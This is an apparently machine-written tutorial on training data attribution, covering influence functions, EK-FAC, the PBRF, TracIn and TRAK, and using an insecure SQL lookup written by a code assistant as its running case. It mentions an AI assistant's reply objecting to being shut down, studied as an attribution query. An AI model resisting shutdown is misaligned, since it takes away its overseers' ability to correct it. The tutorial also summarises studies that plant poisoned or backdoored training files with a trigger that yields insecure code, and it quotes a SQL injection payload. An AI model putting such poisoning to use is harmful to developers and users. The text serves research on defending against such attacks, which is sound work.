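# Tracing a model's behaviour to individual training examples, and how well the methods work on code

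## What does it mean for a training example to be responsible for an output?

Training data attribution is the study of how to trace a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. A *training example* is one item of that data, such as a document, a source file, a single function, or a prompt paired with its answer. A *query* is the output someone wants to trace. An attribution method takes a query and gives each training example a score for how much it contributed. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses: choosing better training data, tracing facts, defending against poisoned data, and pricing data so that its owners can be paid.

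Suppose a developer asks a code assistant for a function that looks up a customer by name. The assistant writes one that builds the database command by joining the name into a string: `"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`. The function works, but it is vulnerable to what programmers call SQL injection. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name gets back every row in the table, because the database reads the visitor's text as part of the command. The developer reports the flaw, and someone at the company that built the assistant asks which training files led it to write that code.

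Flaws of this sort are common. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six coding agents on 450 programming tasks whose specifications never mentioned security. The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the strongest, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Training data has flaws too. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) compared the Stack v2, a public dataset for training code models, with the version histories of nearly all public repositories. Even the deduplicated version of the dataset contains files vulnerable to 6,947 catalogued security flaws. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, counts ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with insecure generated code. However, an association across a whole dataset doesn't link one output to one file, which is what the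 company wants.

### How a model takes in an example

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters* or weights. GPT-1 had 117 million of them in 2018, and Kimi K2 had a trillion in 2025 (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, *Tracing the Data Trail*, 2026). The model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

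Training uses the same next-token prediction. The software feeds the model a training example and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that follow. The *loss* measures how poor the predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, added up over the example. A correct token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

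The *gradient* of the loss on an example $z$, written $\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$, is a list with one number for each parameter in $\theta$. It gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase the loss on that example. Training therefore takes a small step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. (Real training runs average the gradients of many examples at each step, and usually rescale them.)

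Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining* uses an enormous general corpus, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes as a massive portion of the web. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set chosen for a purpose, such as programming requests with good answers. Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set. Suppose one block of the model is a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and training adjusts only those 65,536 numbers. The gradients shrink in the same proportion, so storing one for every training example takes much less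 space.

The training procedure does not record which example changed which parameter. All the examples adjust the same parameters, and the finished model holds only the accumulated result. By default, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, the parameters contain no link back to the training data, so anyone who wants that link has to reconstruct it.

### The leave-one-out effect

The cleanest definition of responsibility is a counterfactual one. Train the model on everything, train it again on everything except one example, and see how much worse or better the second model predicts the query. The difference is the *leave-one-out effect* of the example $z$ on the query $q$:

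$$\Delta(z,q) = \mathcal{L}(q;\theta_{\setminus z}) - \mathcal{L}(q;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters after full training and $\theta_{\setminus z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$. A positive value means that removing $z$ made the query less likely, so $z$ had been pushing the model towards it. A file that passes names to the database safely would presumably score below zero for the insecure lookup. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, an effect of 0.1 means that the retrained model gives the same function about 90% of its former probability. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) treats this difference as the ground truth that attribution methods try to approximate. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*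 (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work in statistics.

Measuring leave-one-out effects by retraining takes too long. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 365 million short passages and documents. Measuring every leave-one-out effect would take 365 million more training runs, or a million years at one day per run, one after another. That corpus, at 160 billion tokens, is also small by current standards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Restricting the search to fine-tuning data helps, but retraining for each of 80,000 files at an hour per run would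 still take about nine years, though the retrained models could be reused for every later query.

Even with unlimited computing power, leave-one-out would not account for interactions between examples. Suppose the same flawed helper function appears in 500 repositories. Removing one copy leaves 499, so the loss hardly changes and each copy scores near zero, even though the model learned the flaw from the copies together. Zhang and colleagues list this as a weakness of the method. The best-known remedy, Data Shapley, averages an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the training data. With $n$ examples there are $2^n$ subsets, so the exact calculation is even less feasible than leave-one-out.

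A change in loss also doesn't quite measure what the company cares about. Deleting a file might make the exact text of the insecure function less likely, while the model still inserts names directly into commands using different variable names. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection in general form and proposes comparing what the two models write, counting an example as responsible if the meaning changes. That seems the better definition for someone who wants to remove a flaw. Existing methods nevertheless estimate the change in loss because it is smooth and far easier to approximate. Chance differences between training runs add noise to either measure.

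### Influence, support and provenance

The question "which files taught it that?" has at least three meanings. An example has *influence*, in the leave-one-out sense, if training without it would have changed the output. It provides *support* if it states or demonstrates what the output contains. The output's *provenance* is the file its text derives from, along with that file's author and licence.

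These can pick out different files. If the company could settle all three for the insecure lookup, the best support might be a beginners' tutorial that explains how to build a database command by joining strings. Thousands of other pages teach the same method, so deleting the tutorial would change nothing. The provenance might be a helper function in an old web-shop project, which the assistant reproduced almost line for line, including the comment. The training data contains forty copies of that helper, so deleting one would also change very little. The largest influence might be a script in the fine-tuning set that never touches a database. It builds file paths and log messages by joining strings, and it made the model somewhat more likely to do the same whenever it combines a variable with text. Removing that script and others like it could weaken the habit, but it would not tell the web-shop's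 author why the code has lost its licence notice.

Worledge and colleagues formally distinguish support from influence, calling them "corroborative" and "contributive" attribution. A support score compares an output with a source and doesn't depend on the model. A tutorial that supports a function would still support it if a different model had written it, and the tutorial need not be in any model's training data. An influence score is defined only for training examples and only relative to a particular model. They suggest treating an exact match between a training example and an output as possible memorisation when the example also has high influence on the output.

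Establishing provenance, by contrast, requires a historical record. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the Stack v2 sometimes lists the wrong origin for a file because a programmer had copied it from an earlier project, possibly one with a different licence. The original can therefore be outside the training set. Matching text also doesn't prove that one piece of code came from another, since programmers often write the same short idiom independently.

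Influence and support differ in practice, at least for prose. Chang and colleagues took facts that a model could complete, such as the country a college is in, and compared ways of finding the passages behind them. A standard text-search formula was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their own gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raised the model's probability of the right answer. Many of those passages merely reinforced a common name or the kind of answer that fits the question. The gap between influence and support narrowed with larger models and longer training. However, Chang and colleagues measured influence by training the model for one extra step on a passage, because removing the passage and retraining was impractical.

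Verbatim overlap is also weaker evidence than it looks. The search tool OLMoTrace finds stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as support for it.

The published experiment closest to the opening case does not clearly separate influence from support. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) hid malicious examples (20 for most of the attacks) among 80,000 clean Python files and fine-tuned a code model on the mixture. The model then wrote insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. To trace a bad completion, their system, CodeTracer, uses a second language model to summarise the unsafe logic. It then retrieves the training files with the most similar code and uses the second model to judge whether each file expresses the same unsafe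 behaviour.

That judgement is a test of support. It can stand in for influence here because the files that display the flaw are the ones the attacker inserted to cause it. For a bad habit spread over thousands of honest files, the same test would presumably flag them all without showing which ones influenced the model. Gao and colleagues limit their claim to planted examples. They rule out gradient methods because companies rarely keep the gradients from training, but a company that still has the model and the files can compute new gradients, as Chang and colleagues did for their whole corpus.

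### The prompt and the author

The flaw may come from the prompt rather than the training data. A code assistant reads the files around the one it is editing, and those files can be insecure themselves. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every agent tested on C and C++ projects wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. In an earlier study, *SoK* (2025), models shown a single vulnerable example did not pick up its flaw, and models shown the repaired version did no better. Both results can hold, because one example in a prompt influences a model much less than a whole project written in the same careless style. The later experiment is also closer to how developers now use these tools. Before searching the training data, the company can test the prompt by deleting the suspect file from it and running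 the request again, which requires no retraining.

Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, distinguish both of these from the problem of working out which model or person wrote a given text. A teacher with a suspicious essay faces that problem, but the company already knows that its own assistant wrote the function.

### Three families of method

Some attribution methods do retrain the model many times on different subsets of the data, but nobody can afford this for a large pretrained model. Three families remain that score single examples without retraining:

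- *Influence functions* estimate the leave-one-out effect from the gradient of the query, the gradient of the training example, and the curvature of the training loss.
- Cheaper gradient-based estimators simplify the curvature or leave it out, and score an example mainly by how closely its gradient lines up with the query's.
- Similarity search sets the training process aside and ranks examples by the words they share with the query, or by how close the two lie in a model's internal representation.

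## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example?

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without training the model a second time. It uses derivatives to estimate how the trained parameters would move if the example counted for slightly less, and how that movement would change the loss on the query. The technique goes back to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning.

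### The derivation

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; J(\theta') + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the share of $z$ in the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

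$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The first term gives the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second gives the gradient of the training example. Solving for the movement:

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

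By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at the rate of the query's gradient times this movement. Multiplying by $-1/n$, the change in weight that removes the example, gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

The query gradient shows which parameter changes affect the query. The training gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, the example pushes the parameters. If the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and so is its influence. Koh and Liang point out that outliers can dominate because their high losses produce large gradients.

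The inverse Hessian determines how far the example's pull moves the parameters. They move little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because even a small step would badly hurt the model's predictions on other examples, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang showed that this factor matters using a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, although many made the model worse at this.

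As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive score marks an example that supported the query. Some published scores use the opposite sign. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, so a negative score marks a helpful one, and the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same convention. Anyone who sorts the scores in the wrong direction will find the examples that discouraged the output.

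### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the targets 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each target $t$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta - t)^2$. The value of $\theta$ that minimises the total loss is the mean, 4. Without the 10, it is 2.

To compute the influence estimate, we start with the gradient on the 10, which is $4 - 10 = -6$. The average loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H^{-1}$ is also 1. The parameter therefore moves at a rate of $+6$ per unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 changes its weight by $-\tfrac14$, so the estimated change in the parameter is $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5.

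Now suppose the query has target 2. Its loss is 2 when $\theta$ is 4 and 0 when $\theta$ is 2, so removing the 10 changes the loss by $-2$. The query gradient at 4 is $4 - 2 = 2$, and the formula gives $\tfrac14 \times 2 \times 1 \times (-6) = -3$. This estimate has the right sign, because including the 10 had moved $\theta$ away from the query's target, but its magnitude is 50% too large.

Two approximations cause the gap, and their errors partly cancel. First, the formula underestimates how far the parameter moves because it uses the curvature of the full training set. Each target contributes a quarter of that curvature, so removing the 10 leaves three quarters, and the real shift is $1.5 / 0.75 = 2$. Second, the formula treats the query loss as a straight line with slope 2, although the loss flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 2. At the estimated parameter of 2.5, the actual loss has fallen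 by only 1.875. Correcting only the shift would make the estimate worse, $-4$ instead of $-3$.

The missing curvature would be negligible in this model if there were a million targets. It may not be negligible in a model with as many parameters as training examples, because a single example can supply much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing each example's estimated parameter shift by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's own share of the curvature. Here $h$ is a quarter, and the correction turns $-1.5$ into exactly $-2$. They tested the correction on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The ordinary estimate usually understated the effect of retraining, while the rescaled estimate came close to it. Logistic regression has the well-behaved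 loss that the derivation assumes, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

### Why the inverse Hessian is the obstacle

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which take up about four million terabytes at four bytes each. Even for the 65,536 LoRA parameters of a single block in the earlier example, it would have 4.3 billion entries. Inverting the Hessian is harder still than storing it, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

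Koh and Liang avoid computing the inverse Hessian itself, since the formula uses only its product with a gradient. They compute $s_q = H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}(q;\theta)$ once for each query, then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. To find $s_q$, they multiply the Hessian by various vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require constructing the full matrix.

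They tried two solvers. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, improves its answer step by step, but each step passes through the entire training set. The alternative, later known as LiSSA, starts with $r = v$, where $v$ is the query gradient, and repeats

$$r \leftarrow v + (I - H)\,r$$

The repetition settles when $Hr = v$, so $r$ is then the required product, $H^{-1}v$. If $H$ were the single number 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the successive values would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The method requires scaling the loss so that the curvature nowhere exceeds 1. LiSSA needs little computation because each step estimates $H$ from one randomly chosen training example or a small batch. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates for a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters.

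LiSSA is still slow for a large language model. It often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much compute as calculating a gradient, and it has to start again for every new query.

### EK-FAC

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model in earlier work. They fitted a compact approximation of the curvature, called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), once per model and inverted it directly, instead of solving a new system of equations for each query.

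The estimate uses the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ in place of the Hessian. $G$ treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and, unlike the network's Hessian, never has negative curvature. Adding a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*, ensures that the matrix has an inverse.

The next step is to assume that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. The matrix then reduces to one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

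A single block is still far too large. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it would have about 280 trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight has a simple form: the activation entering the weight times the gradient at the output it feeds. The curvature block is an average of products of such terms. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines, replaces the average of the products with the product of two averages:

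$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

Here $A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs, and $\otimes$ (the Kronecker product) multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. This approximation would be exact if the inputs and output gradients were independent. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so the software inverts two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices instead of the full block.

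EK-FAC adds an eigenvalue correction that reduces some of the error in K-FAC. K-FAC determines a set of directions in parameter space and how strongly the loss curves along each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions but re-estimates the curvature along them from the gradients. This helps with language models because the gradient of a passage is a sum over its tokens. K-FAC's simplest form treats the tokens as unrelated to one another, while EK-FAC's new estimates use the whole sum.

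Grosse and colleagues also simplified the calculation by computing influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token separately, and holding the attention layers fixed. Even with a fast way to compute the inverse, computing the training gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. They therefore either preselected 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, or scanned at least ten million unfiltered passages for many queries at once. Preselection by shared words can miss passages related to the query only in meaning, and such passages influenced the larger models. For example, one query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. For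 the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

The size of the scores matters to anyone looking for one responsible file. On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, a score of 1 means adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. Across the eight queries they plotted, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from a great many passages.

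It is less clear how much a more accurate approximation of the curvature helps. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction with small language models and compressed gradients, and used plain K-FAC.

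### Fragility in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Their loss has many low points, so retraining may end at a different one. It also has flat directions, which make the Hessian impossible to invert. It can curve downwards too, and there the formula implies that giving an example more weight makes the model worse at predicting it. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting.

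Koh and Liang tested a case that broke these assumptions. They trained a small image network of 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps, and added damping. For each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, they removed the image and continued training from the finished parameters, rather than starting from scratch. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

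That result did not carry over well to other networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with tiny networks trained on flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, influence estimates and retraining ranked the examples almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The accuracy of the estimates also depended heavily on the test example.

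The solver can't have caused these failures, because the Hessian was exact. Unfinished training probably didn't either, since Basu and colleagues trained to convergence and retrained from the finished parameters. The remaining possible causes are the straight-line approximation, which they blame, and the damping they had to add when the Hessian had no inverse. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the retrained models were themselves too noisy to be a good standard of comparison. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause of the fragility unclear, and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

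### The reply: a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues accept that the estimates match retraining poorly. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) they argue that the mismatch is mostly not an error, because the formula approximates something other than retraining. They split the difference between the two into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because the formula describes a movement away from the finished parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different minimum.
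- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving far from the finished parameters.
- The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stopped early. Retraining then also reflects the effect of training for longer.
- *Linearization error* comes from replacing curves with straight lines, as in the example with four targets.
- *Solver error* comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

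All five sources of the difference were measured on networks for regression, image and language tasks, and the three gaps accounted for most of it every time. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

What remains after setting the gaps aside is the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF is the set of parameters that solves a modified training problem:

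$$\theta_\varepsilon^{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta',\theta^s) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta') \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta'-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

with $\varepsilon = -1/n$ for a removal. The middle term pushes the model to predict $z$ less well. The last keeps the parameters near where they were. The first keeps the predictions on the training set near where they were, and it measures the distance with a Bregman divergence. If $y$ and $y^s$ are the new and old outputs on example $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss as a function of the output, then

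$$D_i = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

The Bregman divergence is the difference between the loss and its tangent line at the old output. It is zero when the output hasn't changed. For half the squared error, it reduces to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, where $y$ is the new output and $y^s$ is the old one. This doesn't depend on the original target, so the modified problem treats the model's existing predictions as correct, even if training had not finished.

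In the example with four targets, suppose training had stopped at 5 instead of 4. Retraining to the end without the 10 still gives 2, a change of $-3$, but a third of that change would have happened just by finishing training with the 10 included. The PBRF (without damping) starts from 5 and uses 5 as the correct answer for every target. Pushing away from the 10 then moves it to 3.33. The influence formula gives 3.75, which is much closer to the PBRF than to retraining.

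Differentiating the PBRF at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$, the damped Gauss-Newton formula that practitioners were already using. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their internal activations, therefore describes this formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, so using it to estimate full removal still introduces linearization error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original influence-function formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to drop that formula's unrealistic assumptions.

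Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
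| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining correlations are based on only 20 deleted examples per network, so most are hard to distinguish from zero. Those examples were also chosen at random, whereas Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from the most influential images, whose effects are easier to detect above the noise. The influence estimates agree much more closely with the PBRF, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

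### What the reply concedes

The reply keeps the formula but gives up the leave-one-out effect as its target. For the company with the insecure lookup, a high score for a file now means roughly that the insecure function would become less likely if engineers adjusted the existing model to unlearn that file while holding the model's other predictions steady. The score doesn't predict what a new model would write after training from scratch without the file. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, never needed that prediction. They also think a good attribution score should exclude the effect of extra training. Their argument is persuasive for the non-convergence gap but less so for the warm-start gap, since a company that cleans its data and trains a new model starts from scratch.

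Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and on the language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, with far less computation, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. They did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model, such as the formation of new circuits. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, raise the more basic concern that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

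The leave-one-out effect is also an imperfect standard. Training runs differ by chance, so comparing one run with an example to one run without it partly measures luck. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how an example changes the whole spread of models that training could produce. In one small regression task, removing a certain data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. They also prove, under assumptions that don't include a bowl-shaped loss, that influence functions approximate the result of following an example's effect through every step of a long enough training run. This gives the formula a justification for neural networks that the 1974 derivation could not. In experiments, however, following the steps directly tends to be more accurate, though it takes more computation.

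To test influence scores on language models, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on all the data, and the other on the same data without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence scores, including those computed with K-FAC, identified the omitted sentences. On average, the top-scoring sentences were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

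## How do cheaper gradient methods approximate influence?

One formula covers nearly every method in this family. Write $g_q$ for the gradient of the query and $g_z$ for the gradient of a training example:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = g_q^\top M\, g_z$$

An influence function uses the inverse Hessian as $M$. (The factor $1/n$ doesn't affect the ranking.) EK-FAC makes that inverse practical to compute, but the training gradients are still very large. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing one for every training example is impractical, so EK-FAC users recompute them all for each new batch of queries. Methods that need less computation simplify $M$, shrink the gradients, or both.

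Grad-Dot drops $M$ and takes the plain dot product of the two gradients. A training step on $z$ lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\, g_q^\top g_z$, so Grad-Dot estimates the effect of one more step on $z$. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so it compares only their directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has gradient (1, 1).

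| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 1 |
| Inverse curvature, $H = \text{diag}(9,1)$ | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| Inverse curvature, $H = \text{diag}(1,9)$ | 3 | 1.11 |

A's gradient is large along the first parameter and zero along the second, while B's is smaller but points in exactly the query's direction. In the third row, the training loss has nine times as much curvature along the first parameter as along the second. The other training examples strongly constrain the first parameter, so A barely changes it and B has more influence. Cosine also ranks B higher, but only by coincidence, since it doesn't account for curvature. In the last row, the curvature is greater along the second parameter, so A has more influence, but cosine still ranks B higher.

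Pruthi and colleagues' TracIn (2020) keeps the plain dot product but takes it at several points in training:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \sum_c \eta_c\, g_q(\theta_c)^\top g_z(\theta_c)$$

TracIn adds up how much the query's loss fell each time training used $z$. The exact sum would require the parameters from every step, so in practice TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints $\theta_c$, each with its learning rate $\eta_c$. Early checkpoints help because the final model may already predict an example so well that its gradient has almost vanished. But TracIn treats every update as permanent, although later training can undo or amplify it. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues call TracIn's connection to the leave-one-out effect unclear, but note its record in finding mislabelled data and choosing fine-tuning data.

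### Why large gradients crowd the top ranks

A dot product grows in proportion to the length of $g_z$, so an example whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' can outrank them even if its direction matches the query's gradient much less closely. It will do so for many queries.

Short examples can have large gradients, as can the poorly predicted outliers that Koh and Liang warned about. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that shorter responses had larger gradients because the loss they used averages over tokens. Summing the token losses instead would presumably give long examples larger gradients. Choe and colleagues found that ordinary influence functions, despite using the inverse Hessian, frequently returned outliers with large gradients. They therefore normalised each score by the example's *self-influence*, $g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$, which estimates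 the example's effect on its own loss.

Normalising also discards information. Suppose example C has gradient (0.01, 0.01). Its cosine with the query is 1, the same as B's, although removing C would change the query's loss only a hundredth as much as removing B. A large gradient can also reflect real influence, for instance when the model learned something that only one unusual file contains.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, rescaling the gradients layer by layer sometimes improved TracIn's results and sometimes worsened them. They fine-tuned three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on data with planted examples, then counted how many of each method's top ten were planted. One dataset had 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones. For Llama-2-7B, rescaling raised the planted share of TracIn's top ten from 4% to 64%. Another dataset had 100 examples that falsely gave silver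 the chemical symbol Na, among 900 clean ones. There, rescaling lowered the share from 72% to 69% for Llama-2-7B and from 86% to 58% for Llama-3-8B. Nobody can know in advance whether rescaling will help on a new query, so it seems sensible to compute influence with and without it and look at where the results disagree.

### Shrinking the gradients

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses each gradient with a *random projection*, multiplying it by a matrix $P$ of random numbers to reduce millions of entries to a few thousand. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that, with high probability, the projected gradients have nearly the same dot products as the originals after rescaling, so the short vectors can replace the long ones.

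TRAK's formula comes from treating the network as a much simpler model. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and let $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near the final parameters, $f$ is roughly a linear function of the parameters. Training the network then looks like logistic regression with the gradients of $f$ as its inputs, and statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981. Applied to the projected gradients $\phi = P\,\nabla f$, a simplified version gives

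$$\text{score}(z,q) = \phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,(1-p_z)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all training examples. Apart from its sign, $\phi_z(1-p_z)$ is the projected gradient of the loss, so the formula fits the template with $M = P^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}P$. Park and colleagues note that the Gauss-Newton matrix leads to the same estimator. The factor they removed from the 1981 formula includes a division by $1-h$, the correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins found so useful. Park and colleagues saw little effect from it in their own experiments.

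TRAK also reduces noise by averaging its scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and then setting small scores to zero. The subsets should help with duplicated examples, because some models never see a given copy. They would not help much with the flawed helper function in 500 repositories, since any random half of the data would contain about 250 copies. On image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK predicted the effects of retraining about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, while using less than a hundredth of the compute.

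The projection becomes difficult for larger models because it needs so much memory. Reducing 8 billion parameters to about 4,000 numbers requires a matrix $P$ of 128 terabytes. TRAK has software to reduce the memory needed, but when Choe and colleagues tried it on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

Their own method, LoGra, avoids the large matrix. Like K-FAC, it works with the two parts of a layer's gradient: the activation $x_t$ entering the layer at each token, and the gradient $\delta_t$ at its output. LoGra projects these two vectors separately before combining them:

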